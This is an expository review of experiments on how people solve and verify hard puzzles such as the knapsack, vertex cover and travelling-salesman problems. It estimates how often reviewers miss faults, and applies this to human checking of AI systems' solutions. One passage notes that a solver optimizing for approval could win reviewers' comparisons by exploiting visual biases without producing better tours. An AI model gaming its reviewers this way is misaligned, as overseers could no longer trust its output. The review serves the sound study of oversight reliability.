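Instances are also harder when values and weights are closely correlated. The items then offer nearly the same value per unit of weight, so ranking them takes accurate division. In one of Murawski and Bossaerts's instances, the correlation was perfect and the greedy rule could not rank the items. Researchers use this property to make hard puzzles. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024), for example, describes 18-item instances with an average correlation of 0.98. However, Murawski and Bossaerts had only eight instances, so they could not separate the effect of the correlation from that of Sahni-k.

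Murawski and Bossaerts also tried a measure based on dynamic programming, a computer method that solves a knapsack problem by filling in a large table of intermediate results. It did not predict people's success. They had expected this, because the table is far too big to hold in mind. How hard an instance is for people therefore depends partly on which methods they can use.

Sahni-k is a limited measure of difficulty because it is specific to one algorithm for one type of puzzle, and calculating it requires knowing the optimum. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why people failed at a puzzle, but not to warn them before they try.

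### Networks with many loops

Another way to predict a puzzle's difficulty is to look at how its parts depend on one another. In the *set cover* problem, the solver picks the fewest activities that together achieve every goal on a list. Vertex cover is a special case in which the goals are the links to cover and the activities are the points.

Loops make such puzzles harder. Suppose four points form a chain with links AB, BC and CD. The solver can start at one end, where either A or B must cover AB. Choosing B is never worse, because B also covers BC. That leaves only CD, which either C or D can cover, so the solver reaches an optimal solution one local decision at a time. The pentagon has no end to start from, and a choice at one corner affects the choices all the way around the ring.

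The *treewidth* of a network measures how much it differs from a tree, which is a connected network without loops. A tree has treewidth 1, while a network of *n* points that are all linked to one another has treewidth *n* − 1. One exact algorithm for set cover has a running time proportional to 2^*w* on networks of the same size with treewidth *w*, so it should take about 500 times as long when the treewidth is 14 as when it is 5.

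Reichman, Lieder and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Challenges of Means Selection Problems*, tested whether treewidth affects how well people solve problems. They built 20 networks, each with 24 activities, 24 goals and 96 links, and varied the treewidth from 5 to 14. Each of 655 people recruited online tried to solve the set cover problem on one network. More than 90% found an optimal solution at treewidth 5, compared with about 30% at treewidth 14. Treewidth accounted for 45% of the variation in success between networks. In a second experiment, 545 people chose five activities to achieve as many goals as possible, and treewidth accounted for 20% of the variation.

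A drawing with 96 lines is hard to read, and networks with high treewidth may look more tangled. Reichman and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, in which 600 people saw a list of the goals each activity would achieve instead of a drawing. Success still fell as treewidth rose (the correlation was −0.76, compared with −0.59 in the first experiment), so a confusing picture can't be the whole explanation.

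It is less clear whether people notice that an instance is hard. In the set cover experiment, people tended to take longer on puzzles with higher treewidth and to rate them as more difficult, but neither tendency was statistically significant. The experiment used only 20 networks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the knapsack experiments, people did put more effort into instances with a higher Sahni-k.

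Thirty people in the first set cover experiment submitted sets of activities that missed at least one goal, even though the program put a checkmark next to each goal they had achieved. Reichman and colleagues assumed these people hadn't followed the instructions and excluded them. The success rates therefore describe only people who submitted valid solutions.

### How close the target is

Treewidth applies only to puzzles with a network, so it can't be used to compare a knapsack with a tour. Three other measures can, and they apply to the decision version of a puzzle. For the knapsack, this is the question of whether any packing within the weight limit reaches a given target value.

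*Typical-case complexity* is the average difficulty of randomly generated instances. In the knapsack problem, it depends on how high the target value is relative to the total value of all the items. If the weight limit is a fixed share of the total weight, a low target is almost always attainable and a high one almost never is. The threshold is the narrow range between them in which about half of the instances have a solution. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (2018) describes this threshold, and the TSP and 3-SAT have similar ones. Computer programs take longest, on average, near the threshold, so instances there count as having high typical-case complexity. Anyone can calculate this measure without solving the puzzle, but because it describes an average, a particular instance near the threshold may still be easy.

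The second measure, the *number of solutions*, counts the packings that reach the target without breaking the weight limit. An instance with many solutions should be easier because the solver needs to find only one of them.

The third is *instance complexity*, the gap between the target and the best attainable value, divided by the total value of all the items. The name is confusing, because a *small* number means a hard instance. In the three-item example, the total value is 17 and the best attainable value is 10:

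- A target of 4 has four solutions: A alone, B alone, C alone, and B with C. Instance complexity is 6/17, or 0.35.
- A target of 9 has one solution, B with C. Instance complexity is 1/17, or 0.06.
- A target of 11 has no solution. Instance complexity is again 1/17, or 0.06.

With a target of 4, the first item the solver picks settles the question. With a target of 9, the greedy packing falls short, and the solver must find the only packing that works. With a target of 11, the solver must be sure that no packing works. The last two instances have opposite answers, but their instance complexity is the same because a small error about the best attainable value leads to the wrong answer in both.

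### Testing the measures on three puzzles

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, applied these measures to people's answers on the TSP, 3-SAT and the knapsack problem. Each participant answered "yes" or "no" to 64 or 72 instances of one of these problems.

In the TSP task, people had to say whether any route through all the cities was within a given length. They could draw routes on the screen and see their length. The 3-SAT task showed each condition as a light bulb with three switches, and people had to say whether some setting of the variables would light every bulb. They had at most 20 clicks, too few to try all 32 settings. The knapsack data came from an earlier experiment in which people could not click on the items and had to do the sums in their heads.

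| Puzzle | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Variation in accuracy between instances explained by instance complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |

The similar accuracies don't show that the puzzles are equally hard. Franco and colleagues chose the sizes and time limits for the TSP and 3-SAT after pilot tests, to make the tasks neither too easy nor too hard. Guessing alone would give 50% accuracy, so if people either knew the answer or guessed, 85% accuracy would mean that they knew it 70% of the time. Two of the puzzles are also small enough for a computer to try every possibility in an instant, whether the 64 subsets of six items or the 32 settings of five variables.

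On all three puzzles, people made more mistakes near the threshold. Compared with instances elsewhere, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times lower on the TSP, five times lower on 3-SAT and four times lower on the knapsack. On the TSP and 3-SAT, where people could answer before time ran out, they also spent longer on instances with high typical-case complexity but still did worse on them. Among solvable instances, people were more accurate on those with more solutions.

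The TSP result fits what is known about how people draw tours. The cities lay on a square map 1,000 units wide, and the threshold was a length limit of about 3,800 units. The easy instances had limits of roughly 4,430 or 3,180. In 1996, people's tours of 20 points were about 6% too long on average. Someone with that error will easily meet a limit 15% above the shortest length but will often miss one only 2% above it. This may be why the gap between the limit and the shortest route explains so much of the variation.

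For 3-SAT, instance complexity can't distinguish easy "yes" instances from hard ones. It measures the gap between the number of conditions and the largest number that can hold at the same time. When the answer is "yes", all the conditions can hold together, so the gap is always zero. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that even the 17% may reflect a difference between "yes" and "no" instances instead of an effect of difficulty.

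### Answering "yes" and answering "no"

Franco and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy on the TSP and the knapsack between instances where the correct answer was "yes" and those where it was "no". On 3-SAT, people did worse on the "yes" instances. One might have expected more mistakes on "no" instances, since only "yes" answers are sure to have a certificate that is quick to check. People spent less time on "yes" instances of the TSP and 3-SAT, presumably because they could stop once they had found a solution.

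The 3-SAT result is what we would expect if people looked for a solution and answered "no" when they didn't find one. They would always be right when no solution existed, but would sometimes miss a solution that did exist. On the TSP and the knapsack, people must also have answered "yes" when there was no solution. On the TSP, they only had to press a button, not submit a route, so they could answer "yes" on a hunch that a slightly shorter route existed. On the knapsack, some may have added up the numbers wrongly.

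It is harder to say how people arrived at a correct "no". They were more accurate when the target was far out of reach, whereas all the "no" instances should have been about equally difficult if people had merely tried one possibility after another until they ran out of time. Franco and colleagues conclude that people rule out many possibilities at once, for example by noticing a few 3-SAT conditions that can't all hold together. But people may also have roughly estimated the best attainable value and compared it with the target. That would often give the right answer without ruling anything out, so a correct "no" in these experiments is not evidence that the person had anything like a proof.

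The brain-imaging study supports a distinction between reaching an answer and being able to verify it. Franco and colleagues had 20 people answer 56 yes-or-no knapsack questions in a scanner. The participants were right 78% of the time, did worse near the threshold and were about equally accurate on "yes" and "no" instances. The researchers had predicted the similar accuracy because they treat the difficulty of solving an instance as separate from its *proof hardness*, the difficulty of verifying that the answer is correct. Toward the end of the solving time, a brain region that earlier research had linked to uncertainty was more active on "no" instances. People may have felt less sure of those answers, but the researchers didn't ask them how sure they were.

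### Solving and checking are different tasks

All of these experiments required people to find a solution or decide whether one exists, which is different from checking a solution that somebody else presents. In the example with three items and a target of 9, a participant would see the items, the weight limit and the target, and would have to work out whether any packing qualifies. A checker would also see the proposed packing, B and C, and would only need to add up its weights and its values. The weights total 10, which is within the limit, and the values total 10, which is above the target.

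The same two sums would be enough for the check if the target were 4. Checking is equally difficult for both targets, although one is much harder to solve. The measures that predict people's success at solving therefore give no reason to expect more mistakes in checking. The length of the check is a more plausible source of error, since a longer list of items or links gives a person more chances to make a mistake. The 83% accuracy on the knapsack task does not measure how often people would approve a packing that is too heavy or worth too little.

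The two tasks overlap when someone claims that a packing is optimal. To confirm that B and C are the best choice, a checker has to establish that no packing is worth 11 or more. Franco and colleagues' participants had to answer yes-or-no questions of this kind. Here the target is only one above the best attainable value, the smallest gap that whole numbers allow. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* treats the search for the best packing as a series of such questions. After each valid packing, the solver has to decide whether a more valuable one exists. At the optimum, the correct answer is "no", and a checker who has only the packing faces the same question as the solver.

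## How people judge a finished solution

MacGregor, who helped develop the convex-hull account, found only a few experiments in which people judged TSP tours instead of drawing them (*Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, 2017). Tours are a natural place to start because a judge can see the whole solution at a glance and may form an opinion of it without measuring anything.

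### Good-looking tours

In 1999 Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle showed people 30 finished tours of ten points and asked them to rate each one as a figure, from 1 (good) to 5 (poor). For each of six layouts, people saw the shortest possible tour and four others that were between 11% and 47% longer. Average ratings improved steadily as the tours got closer to the optimum. Ormerod and Chronicle took this as a sign that people find short tours by seeing good shapes. If so, the same sense of shape could help a person check a tour that somebody else has drawn.

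Vickers, Lee and colleagues (2006) tested this more strictly in *The aesthetic appeal of minimal structures*. In an early draft, they list several problems with the 1999 tours. The outlines of the layouts were close to regular polygons, so people may have responded to symmetry. The longest tours were about twice as far above the optimum as the tours people usually draw, and some may have crossed themselves, so people could have rated them lower for the crossings without any sense of their length.

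The new experiment used 162 tours of 25 irregularly placed points, none with a crossing. Some were within 5% of the best tour a computer had found, some were 10% to 15% longer, and the rest 20% to 25% longer. Participants rated the "aesthetic appeal" of each tour from 0 to 5, and on average they again rated the shorter tours higher. In the draft, Vickers and colleagues suggest that finding a figure attractive may work like a feeling of confidence, as a rough signal that a solution is good.

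In the published paper, Vickers and colleagues instead emphasize consistent differences between individuals, which the averages had concealed. Participants seemed to disagree about whether the most attractive figure is the one with the shortest outline for a given area or the one with the longest. Vickers and colleagues conclude that researchers can't rely on group averages alone.

This is a problem for checking by eye, because the reviewer is one person, whose taste may differ from the average. A reviewer who likes compact figures will tend to prefer short tours, but one with the opposite taste may prefer long ones. These participants also weren't asked about length. But in a 2001 experiment that Vickers and colleagues describe in the draft, one group was asked to draw the shortest tour they could through each of six layouts, and another group was asked to draw the tour that looked most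 natural or attractive. Some people in the two groups drew exactly the same tours, and the average lengths differed only slightly. However, a few people in the second group drew much longer tours, apparently because they wanted symmetrical figures such as spirals.

### Which of two tours is shorter?

MacGregor asked 20 volunteers about length directly, showing them 30 pairs of tours and giving them ten seconds per pair to say which tour was shorter. The two tours in each pair went through the same 10 or 20 points, and their lengths were within 2% of each other. One tour was rotated by 90 degrees to disguise that the points were the same.

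In 20 of the pairs, one tour had a crossing and the other had none. The tour with the crossing was slightly shorter in nearly all of these pairs, yet people called it the longer one 66% of the time. In the other 10 pairs, neither tour had a crossing, but one enclosed 3% to 46% more area than the other. People chose the tour with the smaller area as the shorter one 62% of the time.

A second experiment, with 20 new volunteers, tested whether the number of crossings matters. People judged a tour without crossings to be shorter than a tour with one crossing 67% of the time, and shorter than a tour with several crossings 71% of the time. When both tours had crossings, they picked the one with fewer crossings 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They seem to have treated any crossings as a flaw, without counting them.

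The same volunteers then compared 12 pairs of tours without crossings. They judged the tour with the smaller area to be shorter 66% of the time. When MacGregor asked them which tour had the smaller area, 91% of their answers were correct, so they could certainly see the differences. Few people seem to know that area influences them, however. After the first experiment, 15 of the 20 volunteers mentioned crossings as something they had considered, but only six mentioned area or a related property. A reviewer's explanation of why a solution looks good may therefore leave out something that affected the decision. (Area may not be the real cause either. In these pairs, the tours with larger areas were also rounder and had fewer dents, and MacGregor couldn't separate these properties.)

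People avoid crossings when they draw tours. It is reasonable to be suspicious of them, because uncrossing two lines always shortens a tour, so a tour with a crossing can't be optimal. But it can still be shorter than a tour without one. For example, suppose a tour has to visit the corners of a rectangle at (0,0), (4,0), (4,3) and (0,3) and a fifth point at (1,1). A tour that visits (0,0), (1,1), (4,3), (4,0) and (0,3) in that order crosses itself and has a length of 16.02. A tour that goes around the rectangle and visits the inner point between the two right-hand corners has no crossing, but its length is 17.77.

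Area is an even worse guide in this example. Only four tours of the five points have no crossing, one for each side of the rectangle that can bend inward to reach the inner point:

| Side that bends inward | Length of the tour | Area enclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 14.58 | 10 |
| Left | 14.65 | 10.5 |
| Top | 15.84 | 8 |
| Right | 17.77 | 7.5 |

In this layout of five points, the tour with the smallest area is the longest, because a long detour cuts a large piece out of the rectangle. One such layout is weak evidence about larger ones. MacGregor thinks both cues may be somewhat useful outside the laboratory, but nobody has measured how often they indicate the shorter tour when people or programs produced the tours.

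MacGregor built the pairs to expose bias. The two tours in each pair were almost equal in length, so people had to judge by other features, and their choices could show which ones. The 66% figure is not a general error rate for checking tours, because somebody who never misses a difference of 5% might have done just as badly. Kyritsis and colleagues found a 47% success rate with four tours, where guessing would give 25%. That is closer to a measure of accuracy, although any such figure depends on how much the tours differ.

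The bias matters most when solutions are close in quality or when the solver is optimizing for approval. A solver that had learned what judges prefer could win more of these comparisons by removing crossings and enclosing less area, without making its tours any shorter.

A judge with a ruler and a few minutes could measure both tours and find out which is shorter. The volunteers had only ten seconds and no ruler, so they had to judge by eye.

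### Can people aim for the best solution?

A judge can't confirm that a tour is the shortest possible by measuring it. A person looking for the shortest tour has the same difficulty, because they have to decide when to stop searching.

Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018, *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*) argue that people don't really try to find the best solution, even when told to. The argument comes from an earlier dissertation (Carruthers, 2015, *The Role of the Goal in Problem Solving Hard Computational Problems*) and starts from a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. According to this theory, a problem solver has a mental picture of the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal, and stops when the current position matches the goal. This only works if the solver can recognize the goal on reaching it.

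In vertex cover, a person can recognize a valid solution by checking one link at a time, without remembering the links already checked. Recognizing the *smallest* cover requires comparing alternatives, and even a few would soon overload a person's working memory. Carruthers and colleagues conclude that a person asked for the smallest cover must be pursuing some similar goal that they can recognize when they have reached it, and call this *goal modification*.

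The replacement could be to settle for any valid cover, or to find the best cover for one small part of the network at a time. A person might also pick a number of points, try to find a cover of that size, and then try a smaller number.

Carruthers and colleagues consider a *minimal* cover the most likely replacement. A valid cover is minimal if removing any single point would make it invalid. Every smallest cover is minimal, but a minimal cover can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose four corridors lead from a central hall to four separate rooms. One guard in the hall can watch all four corridors. Four guards, one in each room, can also watch them, and this cover is minimal because each guard is the only one watching their corridor.

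A person can test whether a cover is minimal by considering one guard at a time. A guard can be removed if every corridor it watches has another guard at the far end. This check takes no knowledge of the rest of the network, so it puts little load on memory. However, it gives no information about covers that place the guards in entirely different positions.

### The experiment with targets

To test the argument, Carruthers and colleagues gave 96 students the same 25 networks of 10 to 45 points. Half the students solved the vertex cover problem, which the instructions described as placing guards in an art gallery. The others solved the *independent set* problem, finding the largest set of points with no links between them. Their instructions described it as finding the largest group of people who don't know one another.

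Solving one problem also solves the other. The points outside a valid cover can't be linked to one another, because nothing would cover the link. In the pentagon, for example, the cover {A, B, D} leaves out C and E, which aren't linked. The smallest cover therefore always leaves out the largest independent set, so everyone faced the same mathematical puzzle on the same networks.

For each problem, 24 students had to find the best solution they could. The other 24 received a target, such as a cover with at most a given number of guards, and could answer "no" if they thought the target was impossible. The target was always the optimal value, so both groups needed the same solutions to succeed.

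| Average result | Vertex cover, asked for the best | Vertex cover, given a target | Independent set, asked for the best | Independent set, given a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal solutions | 41% | 70% | 57% | 84% |
| Minimal covers, or independent sets with no room for another point | 74% | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| Moves per puzzle | 20.8 | 31.3 | 16.7 | 21.2 |
| Backtracking moves per puzzle | 8.2 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

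Across both problems, students with a target found the optimum 77% of the time, compared with 49% for students asked for the best solution. Students with a target also worked harder and backtracked about twice as often. The others stopped earlier, and their covers were about 10% larger than necessary on average.

Carruthers and colleagues regard these results as strong support for goal modification. They argue that the results should not have differed if both groups had the same goal. Of the replacement goals they considered, finding a minimal cover fits the results best. The students produced many more minimal covers than optimal ones, and finding a minimal cover takes little backtracking. Carruthers and colleagues add that the students might have had some other goal that often happens to produce minimal covers.

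The 74% in the table doesn't fit this explanation well, because it means that about a quarter of the covers from students looking for the fewest guards were not minimal. In a valid cover that isn't minimal, at least one guard could be removed without leaving any corridor unwatched. If the students had replaced an impossible goal with one they could recognize, they should have noticed this more often. Some may have been satisfied with any valid cover, or they may have been careless about testing each guard. The explanation fits the independent set problem better, because 91% of the students' sets had no room for another point.

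It is also hard to tell a modified goal from a search that stops too soon. One student may want the smallest cover but give up when no improvement is visible, while another wants only a minimal cover. Both may remove every unnecessary guard and submit the same solution, so the recorded moves can't show which goal each student had.

MacGregor suggests that the two descriptions may be equivalent, since a person who uses crossings to judge tours could be said to have adopted "a valid tour with no crossings" as a goal. He designed his experiments partly to explore the argument in Carruthers's dissertation. He observes that people acted as if they believed they could tell which tour was shorter, but the volunteers had to choose one tour from every pair, so their answers don't show that they believed this.

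### What the target told the students

Students with a target also knew when their solution wasn't good enough. Suppose the smallest cover of a network has six points and two students have each found a cover of seven. The student with a target of six knows that seven is too many and that six may be possible. The student without a target can't tell whether it is worth searching further, and may stop at seven even if they understand the goal. This would also explain why students with targets backtracked more.

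Carruthers and colleagues acknowledge that the target could be reached in every puzzle and was always the best possible value. The students could answer "no", so at the start they had no guarantee that a target could be reached. But anyone who had reached several in a row had reason to trust the next one, and to keep looking when a puzzle seemed impossible.

The experiment therefore shows that a precise target helps people find optimal solutions, at least when the target is the optimal value. It doesn't show that people without a target replace their goal. Carruthers and colleagues would like to repeat the experiment with other targets, including easier ones and ones just beyond the optimum. An easier target would be a useful test because students could still recognize success without learning the best value. If they did as well as before, a recognizable goal would be enough to explain the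 improvement. If they stopped once they met the target, the original improvement would have depended on the target being optimal.

A target just beyond the optimum would test whether people can tell that a solution can't be improved. Someone with a six-point cover and a target of five would have to decide whether to keep searching or answer "no". In the original experiment "no" was never the right answer, so the results don't show how often people would reject an impossible target for good reasons or just give up.

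The argument that people can't recognize an optimum also has exceptions. In the pentagon, for example, counting links is enough to prove that a cover of three corners is the smallest. Carruthers and colleagues allow that similar shortcuts may exist for other networks, but they doubt that beginners have them, because beginners so often submit solutions that aren't optimal. This inference is fair for students who thought they had finished, but weaker for those who stopped even though they knew a better cover might exist. The experiment didn't distinguish between these two groups.

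The researchers had chosen the target to match the optimum, so they knew that any valid cover of that size was optimal. The students didn't know this, and someone reviewing a solution to a new puzzle won't know the best possible value either unless somebody has already worked it out.

### Finding the optimum twice

People who find an optimal solution may not realize that it is optimal. Murawski and Bossaerts looked for evidence of this in people's second attempts at their knapsack puzzles. Among those who found the optimal packing on their first attempt, 31.2% did not find it on their second. Murawski and Bossaerts infer that participants mostly didn't know they had found the optimum.

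The percentage doesn't support the word "mostly". Even if everyone who failed the second time had been unaware that their earlier solution was optimal, they would make up less than a third of the group. The other 68.8% found the optimum again, but that doesn't show whether they knew it was optimal.

The second attempt doesn't clearly show whether someone knew they had found the optimum. Somebody who remembered an optimal packing without knowing it was optimal could try to improve it, fail, and submit it again. The second attempt is also partly a memory test, since a person who was sure of the optimum the first time might forget which items it contained and fail to find it again. Little was at stake, too, because a near miss earned almost as much as the optimum.

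Some people would also have succeeded twice without remembering anything, because they were good at the task or the instance was easy. The published success rates allow a rough estimate of how many. The average was 0.374, with a standard deviation of 0.190 between instances and 0.157 between people. If the effects of person and instance simply add up, and the two attempts are otherwise independent, the expected rate of success after an earlier success is

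0.374 + (0.190² + 0.157²) / 0.374 ≈ 0.54.

The actual rate was 0.69. The gap suggests some participants remembered their packing or learned something useful from the first attempt. This is only a rough indication, since the 20 participants probably found the optimum on about 60 of their 160 first attempts, and some may have been especially good at particular instances.

A better reason to think that few participants *knew* they had the optimum is that they had tried only a small fraction of the possible packings. To know, they would have needed an argument that ruled out nearly all the rest. Some may have had one on an easy instance, but Murawski and Bossaerts didn't ask them for it.

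The instructions give a hint about whether people believed they had found the optimum. Murawski and Bossaerts told participants to press the space bar when they thought they had found the solution, and participants submitted nearly all their attempts this way before time ran out. If they believed they had the best packing each time they pressed it, they were wrong roughly three times in five. But they may often have pressed it only because they had had enough, since the space bar was also the way to move on.

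Researchers could test this directly by asking people, before they learn the answer, how likely their packing is to be optimal. If those who found the optimum gave no higher estimates than those who narrowly missed it on the same instance, people would have no useful sense of when they had found the best solution. Repeating the test with judges who saw only the finished packings could show whether searching for a solution makes a person better at judging it.

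## How reliably people check a solution constraint by constraint

A person who can't tell whether a solution is the best one can still check whether it is valid, one constraint at a time. Each check is easy, but it is less clear how often people check every constraint without making a mistake. Only one group of researchers seems to have measured this on a puzzle that the participants had also tried to solve.

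### Solving and checking the same puzzle

Amir, Amir and colleagues recruited 296 people online for *The more the merrier?* (2018). Some of them had to find a closed loop along the links of a network of numbered points, visiting every point exactly once. The researchers call this puzzle the TSP, but the length of the loop didn't matter. After trying the puzzle themselves, participants accepted or rejected a correct solution, a wrong one and their own.

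On the hard version, only 16 of 85 people found a loop. Of the 69 who failed, 88% accepted the correct loop and 94% rejected the wrong one, so most people who couldn't solve the puzzle could check it. Comparing the 94% with the 19% who solved it somewhat exaggerates the difference, because someone guessing would judge half the solutions correctly but almost never find a loop. Still, both checking rates are far above the 50% expected from guessing.

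Other participants played a game called Geography, in which two players take turns extending a path through a network and the first to reach a dead end loses. They had to name the next move that guarantees a win. This was about as hard as solving the loop puzzle, and 12 of 69 people succeeded. But of the 57 who failed, only 36% accepted the correct move and 45% rejected the wrong one, so they approved the wrong move more often. A checker can confirm a loop by inspecting it, but to confirm that a move wins, they have to think through the opponent's possible replies. People who had already settled on a different move also had a reason to reject the correct one. Amir, Shahar and colleagues (2013), in *On the Verification Complexity of Group Decision-Making Tasks*, had found the same contrast in preliminary experiments.

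Everybody who tried the hard loop puzzle judged the same wrong loop, so the 94% comes from a single example. A loop with a subtler fault might have fooled many more people. Wrong solutions were also common in the experiment, which probably kept people alert. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on Sudoku, graph coloring, satisfiability or scheduling, so estimates for those problems have to come from a simple model of the check and from other kinds of checking work.

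### A check as a series of small tests

Let *d* be the probability that a checker notices a broken constraint on coming to it. If a wrong solution breaks *k* constraints and the checker's slips are independent, the checker overlooks all of them with probability (1 − *d*)^*k*, and catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*.

In the pentagon, the set {A} leaves the links BC, CD and DE uncovered. With *d* = 0.9, a checker will catch at least one of them 99.9% of the time. The set {A, B, C} leaves only DE uncovered, and the same checker will approve it one time in ten. Wrong solutions that are nearly valid are therefore the most likely to be approved. If a solver breaks constraints rarely and at random, most of its wrong solutions will be nearly valid.

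The formula doesn't include the total number of constraints, so a checker who gives every constraint the same attention is as likely to catch a single fault among 200 constraints as among five. A long list makes misses more likely only if the checker gets tired or starts skipping constraints.

False alarms are different. Let *f* be the probability that the checker mistakes a satisfied constraint for a broken one. A correct solution with *m* constraints then draws at least one false alarm with probability

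1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If *f* is 0.5%, only 2.5% of correct covers of the pentagon draw a false alarm. With 200 constraints, 63% of correct solutions do.

A false alarm points to a particular constraint, so the checker can look at that constraint again. Suppose the second look is independent of the first, and the checker rejects a solution only if both looks find the same constraint broken. The share of correct solutions rejected then drops from 63% to 0.5%. The chance of catching a single real fault also falls, from 90% to 81%, because the checker has to notice it twice. A missed fault doesn't show the checker which constraint to look at again, so the checker can catch it only by repeating the whole check.

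The knapsack problem fits this model less well. It has a single weight limit, and the small tests are the steps of a sum. An addition error leads to a wrong verdict only if it moves the total across the limit. The packing with weights of 97, 52 and 116 weighs exactly its limit of 265, so any upward error makes it look too heavy. If a packing were 20 units under the limit, most small errors wouldn't change the verdict.

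### Catching wrong entries in a list

The best measurements of *d* for this kind of work come from people who check typed data against the original forms. The checker goes through the entries in order, and each entry either matches the form or doesn't.

Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, compared two ways of checking typed data, using 560 forms from a Japanese registry of kidney transplants. Operators had typed 104,720 entries and got 358 of them wrong, about one in 290. In the *reading aloud* method, one operator reads out the typed data while another follows along on the form. In *double entry*, an operator types everything again, and any difference between the two versions points to an error. Either the operator who had typed the data or a different one did the check.

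| Share of wrong entries caught | Different operator | Same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Double entry | 88.3% | 69.0% |

Reading aloud missed four errors in ten, even with a different operator. A checker who missed errors at that rate would approve 40% of the solutions that break one constraint and 16% of those that break two.

Students who looked for planted errors in shorter lists did much better. In *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*, a small study from 2011, students checked 680 entries. Those who compared the entries with the originals by eye left an average of about 12 wrong entries, compared with about one for those who read aloud and about 0.5 for those who used double entry. In *Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016), 154 students checked 20 sheets of 34 items each, and many corrected every error.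 The researchers point out that the data was legible, the session was short and nothing distracted the students. The least accurate students spent very little time on the task, but the overall correlation between time and accuracy was weak (0.14) and not statistically significant.

A person checking one small puzzle is much like these students, and can reasonably hope to make no mistakes. Somebody who reviews many solutions in a row, most of them correct, is closer to the registry's operators. Puzzle constraints also take slightly more work to check than comparing two entries. To check a link in a vertex cover, a person has to find both ends and see whether either is in the set, and it is easy to follow the wrong line in a drawing where a hundred lines cross. People may therefore make more mistakes on a tangled network than the registry's rates suggest, though nobody has tested this.

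### When faults are rare

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter T among many Ls, or a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

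A common explanation is that when targets are rare, people tend to need more evidence before calling something a target and to give up searching sooner. Eye-tracking research supports the second part. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer.

Broken constraints can be extremely rare. If one in ten of an AI system's solutions is wrong, and each wrong solution breaks one constraint out of 200, then only one constraint in 2,000 is broken. That is about seven times rarer than faults in the transplant registry. As the system improves, broken constraints become rarer, and the people who check its work may become less likely to notice the ones that remain.

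This effect may be weaker for a puzzle than for an X-ray image. A person searching an image has to decide when to stop, whereas a list of constraints has a definite end. The reviewer's standard of evidence also has less room to shift, since a link either touches a chosen point or doesn't. Both advantages disappear if the reviewer skims the list or looks over a drawing instead of giving an answer for each constraint.

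People also seem to adjust separately to how often each kind of target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a mobile airport-security game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. If people reviewing a work schedule behave like these players, they will catch most of the clashes they see every week but often miss a breach of a rule that is rarely broken.

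Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right, presumably because the feedback taught them how rare the targets were. In one mammography experiment, feedback that exaggerated people's misses instead made them too ready to report a target.

Several obvious remedies have failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list attempts such as making people wait before they answer, showing them half of the items at a time, and using an eye tracker to tell them which areas they hadn't looked at. Planting known targets worked better. In their experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 12 letters, and 10% of the 250 displays contained one. Students found a significantly larger share of these targets when the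 researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either all or half of which contained a T. They also took slightly longer to answer that there was no T (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

Planted targets helped only when they resembled the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had been planted. Planting faulty solutions among those awaiting review should therefore make reviewers better at finding faults of the planted kind, but not necessarily others. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

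Becker and colleagues' first experiment also suggests roughly how low *f* can be. The students reported a T that wasn't there about 1.1% of the time, or less than 0.1% per letter. At that rate, about 17% of correct solutions with 200 constraints would draw a false alarm, compared with 63% in the earlier example. But people who expect few targets are reluctant to report one, so the rate is low partly because of the same caution that makes them miss real targets.

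### Checking twice

If each reader misses a fault 10% of the time, two readers working independently will both miss it 1% of the time, and three will all miss it 0.1% of the time. Further readings don't help if the readers all miss the fault for the same reason, such as a drawing that hides it or a shared misunderstanding of a rule.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, measured how often people miss the same target twice. Twenty students searched 300 displays of 18 or 36 letters for a T, and saw every display twice in random order. People typically miss 5% to 10% of the targets in such simple searches. The students missed the same T both times about as often as they would if their misses were independent. On a grainy background that imitated a mammogram, other participants repeated their misses more often than chance would predict, especially for faint letters.

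A short calculation separates the two kinds of miss. Let *a* and *b* be the miss rates on the first and second viewing, and *c* the share of targets missed both times. If some targets are ones that the person will always miss and the other misses are random, the share always missed is

(*c* − *ab*) / (1 − *a* − *b* + *c*).

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of faults on each of two readings and 4% on both. If the misses were independent, the reviewer would miss only 1% on both. The higher figure would be consistent with a reviewer who always misses 3.6% of the faults and has a 6.7% chance of missing each of the others on each reading. A second reading would then reduce the missed faults from 10% to 4%, but even ten readings would leave about 3.6%.

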